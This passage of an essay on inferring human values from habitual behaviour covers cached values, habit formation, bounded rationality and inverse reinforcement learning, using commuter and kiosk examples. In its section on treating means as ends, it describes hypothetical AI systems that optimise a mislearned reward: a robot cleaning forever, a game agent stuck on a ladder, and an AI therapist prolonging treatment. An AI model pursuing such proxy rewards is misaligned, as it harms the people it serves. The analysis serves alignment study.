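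Sotala also distinguishes wanting something, in the sense of being drawn to it, from liking it. He gives more weight to liking, to avoid counting compulsions that people would rather not have as values. This view would count the father's routine if he feels warmly about it, even if he packs the lunch without thinking, and would discount the habit of a man who can't stop checking his phone but gets no pleasure from it. Sotala calls this a preliminary conjecture, and it has difficulty with duties that people value but don't enjoy. It does show that a value learner can discount some habits without using automaticity as the test.

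### Is there a rational chooser underneath?

Every version of the discounting reading sets aside some behaviour and treats the rest as evidence of what the person wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that the remaining behaviour will always reflect a settled preference. They criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. They argue that these economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The economists explain the faults in the shell, but not how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

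Their main example is Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes either cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. To find his real preference, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how good the fruit would be for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. In that case, he can follow his inclination towards whatever is at the front of the counter without making a reasoning error. Joe's choice would then depend on the display as much as before, even if all his errors were removed.

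Identifying the inner agent with the brain's slow, reflective processes doesn't help. Infante and colleagues note that these processes evolved later than the automatic ones and seem mainly to assist them, so there is no reason to assume they could produce a complete set of preferences by themselves. This directly challenges Muehlhauser's hope for the planning system.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary when energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices. The commuter's case is similar if she cares only about time, because the faster road is then the better one. If she also values scenery, and the old road is slower but prettier, her case is closer to Joe's. On mornings when she stops to think, she might take whichever road her navigation system lists first, and the mixture model would treat the average of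 these choices as a preference.

Bernheim and Rangel have a partial answer. They define welfare by what people choose and make no claim about underlying objectives, so they don't need an inner agent. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later overview of the field, also presents this as an advantage of their approach. Bernheim and Rangel leave cake and fruit unranked if Joe's choices still depend on the display after the analyst has deleted the suspect ones. Infante and colleagues acknowledge that the method ranks only options on which the remaining choices agree. It may therefore give no guidance on many choices where a value learner would want it, and someone still has to judge which situations are suspect.

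In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, the philosopher Lukas Beck (2023) defends the search for corrected preferences more broadly. He argues that it can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. The commuter wants to get to work sooner, knows that the shortcut is faster and has nothing against it, yet she takes the old road. Her driving doesn't fit her aims, and we can see this without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her.

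Coherence is less helpful when it can be restored in more than one way. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug asked a median of $7.12 to sell it, while others, offered a choice between a mug and cash, valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but a student who agreed could either raise the lower figure or reduce the higher one. A value learner that had to buy or sell mugs for her would do better to ask her than to assume that one of the figures was her real preference.

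## Reading habits as evidence of what people want

The students' two prices for a mug came from a single session, but most habits take months or years to form, and the preference reading relies on that history. People usually have a reason for starting a routine. The commuter probably first took the old road because it was the best one she knew, and she probably wouldn't have kept taking it if every drive had been miserable. If so, her habit reflects years of satisfactory drives, and a value learner that discounts it ignores some of its best evidence.

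How much a habit reflects past reward depends on whether it rests on cached values, which keep some trace of that reward, or on repetition alone.

### Tastes that changed two years ago

Suppose a woman buys a drink at a station kiosk every working day. Tea used to be worth 6 points to her and coffee 4, so she got used to buying tea. Her tastes changed two years ago, and now tea is worth 5 and coffee 8. She still buys tea, so she misses out on three points each working day.

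If her habit rests on cached values and the learning rate is 0.1, then within 45 cups the value of tea will have fallen from 6 to almost 5, which is what tea is now worth to her. The value of coffee is still 4, an estimate that is two years old, because a cached value changes only when she takes the action. She keeps buying tea because 5 is higher than 4. A value learner could reasonably infer that she still gets something out of tea, since she would have stopped buying it if its value had dropped below 4, but it couldn't infer that she likes tea better than coffee.

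If repetition built the habit, even the first inference fails. She would still be buying tea if it were now worth −5 to her. Two years of buying tea show only that something once made her start, and the reason may have had little to do with taste. Perhaps the coffee machine was broken during her first month in the job.

Now suppose the tea urn breaks and she has coffee three days running. Its cached value rises from 4 to 4.4, 4.76 and then 5.08, which is enough to overtake tea, and she switches for good. On the repetition account, three coffees reduce the strength of the tea habit from 1 to 0.73 and raise that of coffee to 0.27, so she goes back to tea. (She might also notice how much she enjoyed the coffee and order it on purpose, whatever her habit.)

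The argument that a habit shows what once satisfied someone therefore depends on the cached-value account, or something like it. The evidence that de Wit and colleagues describe gives little support for that account in people.

### Watching someone learn

The argument is stronger when it includes how the habit formed. Even if the finished habit is rigid, the system made up of the habit and the learning that produced it may adapt, as in Kenton and colleagues' example of the thermostat and its designers. Giles and Chan (2020) used simulated demonstrators in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* to show that a demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more about their preferences than one who has finished.

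Their simplest case amounts to a choice between two buttons. One usually gives an apple and the other a banana, but with some probability the fruits are swapped. If that probability is 50%, both buttons are equally likely to give either fruit. A demonstrator who knows this presses either at random, and an observer learns nothing about which fruit she likes. A beginner who doesn't know this might press a button and get an apple. She then tends to press the same button again if she prefers apples, or the other if she prefers bananas. Her second press reveals her preference even though she is wrong about the buttons.

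Giles and Chan also tried a grid of 25 squares with one hole and two rewarding squares. With 25 possible combinations of rewards, a random guess would be right 4% of the time. When the observer wrongly assumed that a learning demonstrator had a fixed policy, it gave the true combination a probability barely above 4% after 181 attempts. Observers that allowed for learning but got its details wrong generally did much better, often reaching 20% or more. When choice precision was high, however, the observer found out more from demonstrators with a fixed policy than from learners.

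These demonstrators were all programs that learned by storing values, so the results apply to people only to the extent that people learn that way. The results suggest that a value learner which starts watching the commuter in her tenth year on the old road has missed the most useful months. It might learn more from what she did after changing jobs or moving house. Giles and Chan also take their results to support the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before researchers record them. Rehearsal makes sense if the observer assumes a fixed policy, but long rehearsal discards the evidence from the learning period and may leave only a habit to record.

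### Preferences that depend on the past

Some people choose their routines deliberately and defend them. If a man books the same cottage every August, has looked into other places and gets cross when his children suggest Spain, he gives better evidence of a preference than a driver who has never thought about her route. The reasons he gives may still be unreliable, since people tend to overlook habit when they explain what they do. He might also defend anything he was used to, and after three summers in Spain he might refuse to go back to the cottage. In that case he enjoys the familiarity that the cottage currently provides, rather than the cottage itself.

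Economists represent this by letting past consumption affect present utility, their term for how good an outcome is for the person. A simple version is

u(c_t − γc_{t−1})

where c_t is what she consumes in this period, c_{t−1} is what she consumed in the last one, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of past consumption that she now takes for granted. Suppose γ is 0.5 and she has been spending £100 a week. She gets the utility of 100 − 50 = 50. If she cuts her spending to £80, she gets the utility of 30 in the first week and of 40 in each week after that. Half of the initial loss disappears once she is used to the lower level. A value learner that measured her resistance in the first week would overestimate what the cut costs her in the long run, though the first week's loss is real.

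Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, applied this kind of reasoning to cigarettes and cocaine, as well as to work, music, television and religion. In their model, utility depends on current consumption c and on a stock S built up by past consumption. In the simplest case, the stock changes at the rate c − δS, where δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption wear off. If δ is 5% a day, the stock of someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day settles at 400, and about half of it remains two weeks after she stops. Her preferences stay the same, but the stock changes how much she wants the next cigarette.

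On their definition, a person is potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. This happens when past consumption makes an extra cigarette more attractive by enough to outweigh the increasing harm of adding to her stock of past consumption. When the effect is strong, there can be a threshold stock below which consumption dwindles to nothing and above which it climbs to a high level. Two people with identical preferences can therefore end up as a heavy smoker and a non-smoker because they started with different stocks. A value learner that assumed a fixed liking for cigarettes would conclude that they had different tastes.

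Becker and Murphy argue that even strong addictions usually involve rational planning, so a smoker's purchases are her best choice given how much she has smoked before. That doesn't mean she is glad to have smoked, since past use in a harmful addiction lowers both her utility and her earnings. They also count a person as rational even if she cares very little about the future. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that the theory fits badly with addicts' ambivalence and their wish for more self-control. Someone already following her best plan would have no reason to ask a friend to hide her cigarettes.

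### Does the economists' model fit real purchases?

In *Habits Revealed*, Crawford (2009) tested the idea that habits belong to a rational lifetime plan, without assuming a formula for utility. He used data on 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, each followed for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997. He checked whether any well-behaved utility function would make all of a household's purchases the best plan, given prices and interest rates. Current and past tobacco could enter the function in many ways, including u(c_t − γc_{t−1}).

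The test splits the price of tobacco into the value of smoking it now and its effect on later utility. Suppose a packet costs 300 pesetas and a smoker expects it to do 200 pesetas' worth of harm next quarter. If she buys it as part of a rational plan, she must value smoking it now at 500. A computer searches for splits that would make the household's purchases consistent with each other, and the model fails if there are none.

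Crawford also checked how often the models would fit purchases made at random:

| What can affect present utility, besides present consumption | Households that fit | Random purchases that fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 points |
| Tobacco in the last quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 points |
| Tobacco in the last two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 points |
| All goods in the last quarter | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 points |

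With habit added, the model fits nearly every household, but it also fits almost as many random shoppers. The version with two quarters of tobacco does best, and it beats chance by only 11.5 points. In the model's favour, Crawford found that many of the households that failed with one quarter of tobacco came close to passing. For half of them, changing the interest rate they faced by about half a percentage point would have been enough to make them pass. He also warns that a household can pass the test even if the model is wrong.

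A rival model based on anticipation, in which present enjoyment depends on what a person is going to consume later, would pass just as often as the habit model. Someone might drink little wine tonight because of last night's bottle or because of tomorrow's party. Crawford and Polisson (2013) prove in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* that any finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases that fits the habit model also fits a matching model of anticipation, and vice versa. Stronger assumptions about the shape of utility can distinguish the two models, but then the answer depends partly on those assumptions. So a good fit to the habit model doesn't by itself show that a person's past is shaping what she wants.

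### A lasting taste or the effect of having chosen before

The standard choice rule implied that something about the old road was worth eleven minutes a trip to the commuter. She may have a lasting taste for the road, or she may value it only because she has driven it so often. Whether closing it would benefit her in the long run depends on which is true. If her taste is lasting, closing the road leaves her worse off by the equivalent of six minutes on every later trip, because she loses eleven and saves five. If she values only the familiarity, and the shortcut would become just as familiar after twenty trips in a row, she loses six minutes a trip for twenty trips and then gains five on each trip after that. She makes up the loss after another 24 trips.

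The economist James Heckman set out this problem around 1980 in work on employment. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. This may be because unemployment itself harms their prospects, or because they differed from other people all along. Heckman called the first effect true state dependence, and showed that unobserved differences between people can look just like it.

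Suppose, to take a simple shopping example, that half of all shoppers choose brand A 80% of the time, the other half choose brand B 80% of the time, and nobody's last purchase affects the next. Someone who has just bought A then has a 68% chance of buying it again. Suppose instead that all shoppers are alike and each repeats the last brand 68% of the time. Each pair of consecutive purchases is equally common in both cases, but sequences of three differ. With lasting tastes, A-A-B and A-B-A each make up 8% of sequences. If the last purchase affects the next, A-A-B makes up 11% and A-B-A only 5%.

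Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi used the order of purchases in this way in a 2010 study of American households buying margarine and orange juice. After allowing for a wide range of lasting tastes, they still found that buying a brand made a household more likely to buy it again, and the effect disappeared when they shuffled the purchases. They thought brand loyalty explained this better than the effort of searching for alternatives or learning about them. If so, a small part of what these households wanted came from what they had bought before.

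Fondness is a less plausible explanation when people keep the same health insurance plan. In 2013 Ben Handel reported on a large American firm that had made all its employees choose a new plan. In later years, employees who did nothing kept the same plan, though premiums had changed a great deal. New employees, who had no existing plan to keep, responded to the new premiums much more than established employees did. Some established employees had a plan that was now worse than another on offer, whatever treatment they might need, and most of them kept it. Handel estimated that employees behaved as if switching cost them about $2,000 on average. A value learner using the preference reading would have to treat this behaviour as fondness for the plan.

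### What the strike showed about the old routes

The 2014 London Underground strike forced some people off their usual journeys without anyone asking them to think about their routes. Larcom and colleagues counted people as commuters only if they used the network between seven and ten every working morning for four weeks, excluding the strike days, and also travelled on at least one of the two strike days. They then compared the commuters the strike had forced off their usual journey with the rest, before and after the strike, so that anything affecting both groups equally would cancel out.

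The 5.4-point difference in switching among 6,946 commuters who had made the same morning journey ten times depends on who is counted as forced off their usual journey by the strike. Larcom and colleagues prefer to count everyone who left that journey during the strike, which may over-represent people who are readier to change. Counting instead those whose usual station closed gives a difference of 2.6 points, and measures based on unusual journey times give between 1.2 and 2.8. Larcom and colleagues think these figures are too low, partly because the data don't show where people changed trains, so someone whose connecting station closed could be put in the wrong group. That is a fair point, but self-selection could also make 5.4 too high.

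Every station was open again after the strike, so people who stayed with a new route could have gone back to their old one. One commuter, who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf, tried starting from Elverson Road during the strike, then alternated between the two for a while before settling on the new route. That looks like someone comparing the routes, and two days is very little time to form a new habit. For these commuters, ten identical mornings had been poor evidence that they preferred the old route to the one they later took. Like the woman at the kiosk, they had either an out-of-date estimate of the alternative or none at all.

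The strike caused no lasting change in what the great majority did, which fits better with reading their habits as preferences. Even their behaviour is imperfect evidence, because they had tried the alternatives on crowded trains during a week of disruption.

The switchers may have been right not to look for a better route earlier, if looking was enough trouble. Larcom and colleagues tried to estimate how much trouble it would have to be. Relative to other commuters, those the strike had forced off their usual route cut their travel time by an average of about 20 seconds a trip, counting those who later went back to it. Larcom and colleagues value the saving of 40 seconds a day at roughly £380 over four years. Trying the best unexplored route for one day would therefore be worthwhile unless it cost a commuter more than £380, which they find implausible, so they conclude that people experiment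 too little. Their calculation values 40 seconds at a proportionate share of a saving of 44 minutes, though many people might not notice 40 seconds. But if the whole gain went to the 5% or so who switched, each of them saved more than six minutes a trip, which is enough to justify a morning spent trying another route.

### Treating a means as an end

Even when a habit reflects a preference, a value learner still has to work out whether the person wants the thing itself or something it leads to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, a helpful assistant would cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it would look for healthier ice cream.

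Cached values make it easy to mistake a means for an end. The cached value of an action includes the value of what it leads to, so a person could have a strong habit of eating vegetables entirely because of their effect on her health. In that case, a value learner that uses the strength of the habit to measure how much she likes vegetables would wrongly include eating them in her reward function as an end in itself.

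Marklund and colleagues show that a small error of this kind can do a lot of damage. Their example has three states, which we can picture as the life of a woman who gives dinner parties. She waits for a date that suits her friends, which comes up every 100 days on average, and each day of waiting is worth 0 to her. She then spends a day cleaning, which she dislikes and values at −1. The party the next day is worth 100, and then the wait begins again. A full round takes 102 days on average and brings her 99 points, or about 0.97 a day.

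Suppose a value learner wrongly infers from how reliably she cleans that each day of cleaning is worth 2 points. The true value is −1, so the error is only three points on a scale where the party is worth 100. Under the wrong estimate, holding the parties earns 102 points in 102 days, or 1 point a day, while cleaning every day and never holding the party earns 2 points a day. A household robot that maximised this reward would keep cleaning for ever, which is the worst policy available to her.

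The damage depends on two features of the example. What she really wants can't happen often, and she can repeat the unpleasant means to it as often as she likes. Many habits have the second feature. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-state example, and leave more complicated settings to future work.

They also show how the error can arise in a common method of learning rewards, in which people compare short clips of behaviour. The method assumes that people judge only what happens within each clip. If they also consider the situation at the end of the clip, and each clip covers a single step, the learned reward will match the value of each state, including everything expected to follow from it. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a program trained on learned rewards played *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video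 game in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar failure in therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then lengthen the time. An AI therapist that had learned to value these short periods of resistance could prompt them indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming.

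The commuter's old road is also a means to an end, unless she likes the road itself. If a self-driving car treated her enjoyment of each trip along it as worth eleven minutes of extra driving, it would take her that way to the shops on Saturday even if that added ten minutes.

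## Modelling habits as cheap means for a limited mind

Comparing routes takes time and effort, and a person driving to work usually has other things on her mind, so keeping to a familiar road can be her best policy until enough is at stake. On the bounded-means reading, she may want to save five minutes and still have good reason to take her usual route most mornings.

### A default and the cost of leaving it

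Her default policy is what she would do at the junction before any thought about which road is better now. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the default, P(a) its probability under the policy she actually follows, and V(a) its value. The model assumes that she follows whichever policy makes this quantity as large as possible:

Σ P(a) × V(a) − (1/β) × Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / D(a)]

The first sum is her expected value. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far her policy departs from the default, and is zero if she follows it. Each unit of divergence lowers the total by 1/β, so β is high for someone who finds thinking easy and low for someone who is tired or busy.

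Suppose the shortcut is v minutes better. She takes it with probability p, and would take it with probability d by default. If she raises p slightly, she gains v for each unit of the increase, while the cost of departing from the default goes up by (1/β) × [ln(p/(1−p)) − ln(d/(1−d))]. Her best policy is the one at which gain and cost are equal, which means that

odds of taking the shortcut = default odds × exp(β × v)

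The same argument for any number of options gives

P(action) ∝ D(action) × exp(β × value)

If the default is an even split, as for someone who starts out indifferent, D cancels out and leaves the standard choice rule.

Suppose her default odds are 9 to 1 for the old road, β is 0.2 per minute, and she would rather save the five minutes. Her odds of taking the old road are then 9 × exp(−0.2 × 5), or about 3.3 to 1, so she takes it on 77% of days. Under the standard rule, the same 77% implied that the old road was worth six minutes more to her than the shortcut. That estimate is too high by ln(9) / 0.2, or about eleven minutes a trip, which the rule could only count as something she liked about the road.

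| Minutes the shortcut saves | Days on the old road | What the standard rule infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | Old road better by 11 minutes |
| 5 | 77% | Old road better by 6 minutes |
| 11 | 50% | No preference |
| 20 | 14% | Shortcut better by 9 minutes |

The error is eleven minutes in every row. If the shortcut saved 20 minutes, the standard rule would pick the right road but would still underestimate her wish to save time by more than half.

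Her policy is best for her only if the effort is as great as the formula assumes. Compared with following the default, it saves her about 40 seconds of driving on an average day and takes effort equivalent, for her, to 22 seconds of driving. Taking the shortcut every day would save four and a half minutes, but the effort would be equivalent to eleven and a half. That seems a lot for remembering to turn right, and a note on the dashboard would surely take less effort. The formula measures effort by how unusual the action is for her, regardless of how difficult the thought behind it is.

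A value learner that accepts the model should attribute the effort to her planner, not to her reward function. A self-driving car doesn't share her limits, so it should take the shortcut. If she drives herself, a navigation system that announces the turn can spare her most of the effort of remembering it.

The model also changes how much the value learner should infer from each morning. Suppose, as in the discounting section, that she prefers either the old road or the shortcut by five minutes. A morning on the old road multiplies the odds in favour of the old road by only 1.25, while a morning on the shortcut multiplies the odds in favour of the shortcut by 5.9. The second figure is more than twice what it would be for someone with no habit, because a woman who had the habit and also preferred the old road would leave it on only 4% of days. Four mornings on the old road and one on the shortcut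 therefore give odds of about 2.4 to 1 that she prefers the shortcut. As before, a closed road or a parcel to drop off could explain the one exception.

### Habits as a way to save memory

So far the 9 to 1 default has been assumed without explanation. Gershman (2020), in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, derives it from a limit on memory. Perseveration is the tendency to repeat past choices regardless of what they earned. It is puzzling because a stored record of rewards would be more useful than a stored record of choices and no harder to look up. Gershman argues that a policy takes more memory the more it varies with the situation. He measures this variation as policy complexity, the amount of information a person's actions carry about her situation. Someone who does the same thing in every situation has a policy complexity of zero.

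For a person with limited memory, the best policy follows the rule above, with D(a) equal to how often she takes action a across all situations. This makes her more likely to take an action here if she often takes it elsewhere. A limit on memory is different from a limit on thinking time. Finding the best route between two distant cities may take a lot of computation, even though the route can be as easy to remember as staying on one motorway. A route across an old town may be quick to work out but hard to remember.

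Gershman tested the theory on existing data from 91 people who had learned which key went with which picture, and from 1,000 players of an online game. If the theory is right, the logarithm of an action's past frequency should carry a weight of exactly 1 in people's choices. When he estimated the weight for each person, it fell between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of the first group and 96% of the second. However, people with the simplest policies earned less than the best equally simple policies would have earned, so they may have been using crude rules of thumb. He also measured past frequency over only the last five choices, a much shorter history than that of a ten-year habit.

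Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested the theory on 200 people online with new tasks. In most tasks, participants had two seconds to choose one of three keys for each picture. Suppose two of three pictures share a correct key and the third has its own. Under the standard rule, a mistake on the third picture is equally likely to fall on either wrong key, but a person who saves memory will tend to press the shared one. Lai and Gershman found that people favoured the keys they used most, and did so more strongly when they had more to remember or less time. If a late start halved the commuter's β to 0.1, the model predicts that she would take the old road on 85% of days instead of 77%, even though the shortcut would get her there sooner.

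If the default is her own average behaviour and she uses the junction only on her way to work, the default can't stay at 9 to 1. Once it has fallen to her 77%, she will take the old road on 55% of days, and after two more such rounds on 14%, so the habit would fade by itself. The 77% can last only if something else keeps the default up. For example, if three-fifths of her trips through the junction go somewhere else, and the old road is twelve minutes better for those, her average stays at 90%. Her habit on the way to work would then be a by-product of choosing well on her other trips.

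### When thinking is worth the delay

Other theories address when a person or animal should stop relying on habit and start planning. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's 2005 model, a habit system and a planning system each estimate what the actions are worth, and the system with the less uncertain estimates takes control. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, also account for the reward lost while planning delays action. Their habit system stores a range of possible values for each action. Learning the exact value is useful only if it would change the choice, so the information is worth the expected gain from such changes. The reward lost is the planning time multiplied by the average reward the animal earns per unit of time. The animal plans when the information is worth more than the lost reward.

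Suppose the commuter has tried the shortcut only twice. The old road takes 30 minutes, and she thinks the shortcut is equally likely to take 25 or 45, so she expects it to take 35. If she worked out which was right, she would have a 50% chance of saving five minutes, so the information is worth two and a half minutes on average. After fifty more drives, she knows that the shortcut takes between 34 and 36 minutes. No time in that range would change her choice, so she has nothing to gain by thinking about it. If the council then widens the shortcut and the drive falls to 25 minutes, she still believes it takes at least 34 and keeps taking the old road without checking.

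This would explain why moderately trained rats adjusted when they no longer wanted the food, while overtrained rats kept pressing. It would also explain why rats with two available responses stayed goal-directed. If the two responses are about equally good, their ranges overlap however long training lasts, so it remains worth checking which is better. Keramati and colleagues also point out that rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look from one arm to the other, but do so less after long training.

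The theory has trouble explaining how people respond to what they are told. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that spoken instructions can change what the planning system knows without changing the habit system's stored values, so the calculation that triggers planning stays the same. A neighbour's remark about the widened road would therefore not prompt the commuter to plan. Yet most of the students in Málaga cut back on gold or diamonds after they got a message that one of the two would now cost money. At least for people, being told something must be able to trigger planning directly.

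Some evidence suggests that people adjust how much they rely on habit. Kool, Gershman and Cushman, in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, argue that people count the complexity of planning against it when they choose how to decide. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports an experiment that limited each response to 600 milliseconds. According to one model, at least half of the participants varied the influence of a practised sequence depending on whether it suited their current goal. The rest may have had a habit whose influence did not depend on whether it was useful.

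### Learning values from imperfect choosers

AI researchers have been building such limits into value learning for about a decade. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) allowed for planners who had false beliefs or gave too much weight to the near future. The method inferred preferences and biases together. People who judged the same choices also attributed some of them to systematic errors, and took those errors into account when inferring what the chooser wanted.

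In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) models a person as having an automatic system and a deliberate system, each with its own reward function. The automatic system values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while the deliberate system values them at −1 and 1. Choosing the smoothie requires overriding the automatic system, which subtracts ψ for each point of automatic reward forgone. The person therefore chooses the smoothie if 1 − ψ > −1, or ψ < 2. The automatic system also discounts the future more steeply, so overriding it is easier when the snack is for tomorrow. With the discount rates in Peysakhovich's simulation, the threshold rises to 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 will therefore order a smoothie for tomorrow but eat a doughnut today.

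Peysakhovich then simulated people of this kind on a grid with a doughnut and a smoothie. They took detours to avoid the doughnut, but ate it if they started close by. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that they liked doughnuts, and a helper that relied on this would have offered them one. Inference with the correct two-system model attributed this liking to the automatic system alone. When the model was slightly wrong about whether the automatic system foresees being overruled later, inference still ranked the snacks correctly in one version of the error but not in the other. The method also takes the deliberate system's rewards to be what is good for the person, an assumption that Infante and colleagues dispute.

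In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, because nobody has a full list of human biases. They simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids. These were optimal, shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or hyperbolic discounters, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how they planned, by one of two methods. The first began with 7,000 examples with known rewards. The second used no known rewards and started from a network trained to plan optimally. They scored each method by how much of the available reward someone would earn by planning with the reward function it inferred.

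| How the value learner treats the demonstrator | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimal planning | 67% |
| Assumes the standard choice rule | 80% |
| Learns the planner, starting from optimal planning | 86% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns planner and rewards together from scratch | 3% |

Learning the planner was better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was a poor planner. For optimal demonstrators, an exact planning program recovered 98% of the reward, while both learning methods recovered less than 90%. But that program recovered only 9% when the demonstrator was noisy.

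The last row of the table shows that a model can predict behaviour well and still infer rewards badly. The network that learned everything from scratch was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do on new grids, but its inferred rewards were almost useless.

In an interview with Filan about the paper, Shah said he had since become more sympathetic to the standard rule. The rule gives every action some chance and makes better actions more likely, which is most of what a model needs when the biases are unknown. He also said that a model using the rule would probably treat a systematic mistake as something the person wanted.

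People's errors can help a value learner that understands them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated planners with eight kinds of bias by altering the equation for optimal planning one part at a time. In small random environments, seven of the eight biases could, at some setting, make behaviour reveal more about the rewards than optimal behaviour did, provided that the value learner knew the bias. Their driving example shows why. A simulated driver had one of four reward functions. If she looked seven steps ahead, she drove in much the same way whichever reward function she had, and an observer learned almost nothing. If she looked only three steps ahead, a strong wish for speed led her to overtake by going off the road, and her behaviour then supplied half of the information needed to identify her reward function.

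A known habit can help in the same way. Suppose we are sure that the commuter prefers the shortcut, but not whether she prefers it by 5 minutes or 15. Without a habit, she would take it on 73% of days in the first case and 95% in the second. With a habit that sets default odds of 9 to 1 for the old road, the figures are 23% and 69%. The gap between the two cases is about twice as wide, so we would need fewer mornings to tell them apart.

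Chan and colleagues also found that a value learner that wrongly applied the standard rule to biased planners could do worse than one that made no inference at all. Someone who had never watched the commuter would give even odds on which road she prefers, but someone who applied the standard rule to a year of her mornings would be nearly certain of the wrong one. In many of the simulations, though, assuming the right type of bias was enough, even if the assumed strength was wrong. All of the demonstrators were computer programs, partly because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the answer.

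### When a default explains too much

A value learner that can choose any default can infer any preference from the same behaviour. With β at 0.2, the commuter's 77% fits a default of 50% with a six-minute preference for the old road, a default of 77% with no preference, or a default of 99.4% with a 20-minute preference for the shortcut. Varying the time saved doesn't distinguish a default from a preference, because a 9 to 1 default for the old road predicts the same share of days as an eleven-minute preference for it at every saving.

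The default has to come from somewhere other than the choices it explains. In Gershman's theory, it comes from what the person does in other situations. That isn't enough if she takes the old road in every situation because she likes it, so a value learner should look for times when liking the road made no difference to her choice. Before the shortcut opened, her only alternative took 40 minutes, and she took the old road on 95% of days. She now takes it on 77% of days. If we use 95% as the default, this drop implies that the shortcut is worth about nine minutes more to her than the old road. That is too high if only the five minutes the shortcut saves matter to her, but it correctly shows that she prefers the shortcut.

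Another way is to measure how she chooses in tasks where the rewards are known, as Shah and colleagues did with their simulated demonstrators. Filan mentions that experimenters have set such rewards for people by paying them in lottery tickets. Two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected value. These measurements would apply to her commute only if she chooses roads the way she chooses tickets, but Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks.

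### Habits that save nothing

Some habits don't seem to be a means to anything. The woman at the kiosk could go on buying a drink she no longer likes, and an app company may have formed someone's phone-checking habit for its own purposes. Other habits may be useful only because of other shortcomings. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, researchers simulated mice with stronger or weaker tendencies to repeat choices than real mice have. The real mice's tendency was close to the best for earning rewards, but only because they learned poorly from rewards. Simulated mice that learned better gained nothing from repeating choices.

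A defender of the bounded-means reading can say that having defaults is useful overall, even if a few of them are bad. This is plausible, but it means that the existence of a particular habit is no evidence that it serves a goal. The corrected inference doesn't need that evidence. Its formula works for any default, good or bad, because we infer what she wants only from how far she departs from it.

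It is harder to explain why she doesn't form a better habit. On the repetition account, with a learning rate of 0.1, seven deliberate trips would make the shortcut the stronger response. Even if the effort of each trip were equivalent to losing eleven and a half minutes, the total would be about 80 minutes, and she would recover that within a month by gaining roughly four minutes a trip. The model explains why she takes the old road today but not why she is still taking it next year. She may not have thought of changing, or may underestimate the gain, but then she is making a mistake as well as saving effort.

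### Getting the limits wrong

A detailed model of someone's limits can do more harm than a crude one. Suppose the commuter has no habit and prefers the old road by six minutes because of the bakery. The standard rule would infer this correctly, but a value learner that assumed a 99% default would conclude that she prefers the shortcut by 17 minutes and send her that way.

Predictions also depend on how the penalty for departing from the default grows. In the formula, the penalty is proportional to the divergence, but Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that a penalty that rises with the square of policy complexity fitted people's choices best. Suppose the commuter's penalty rises with the square of the divergence, and she still takes the old road on 77% of days when the shortcut saves five minutes. If the shortcut saved 20 minutes, she would take the old road on about 67% of days, rather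 than the 14% predicted by the original formula. Both versions fit her choices when five minutes are at stake, so a value learner with only those observations would have little basis for predicting what she would do for 20.

A rough model is enough for some decisions. The formula ranks the shortcut higher whenever her default is above 77%, so a navigation system that is confident her default is that high can suggest the turn without knowing how many minutes it is worth to her. A council deciding whether to pay to widen the shortcut does need the number of minutes, and to calculate it, the council would have to know both her default and her β.

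## What could tell the three readings apart

A council could watch the commuter for years without learning her default or her β. Mindermann and Armstrong prove more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour doesn't determine what she wants. They describe a person as a planner paired with a reward function. A pair is compatible with her policy if the planner turns that reward function into what she actually does. Her behaviour rules out many pairs, but it can't rule out any reward function, because every reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces her actual policy.

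### Three pairs that predict the same mornings

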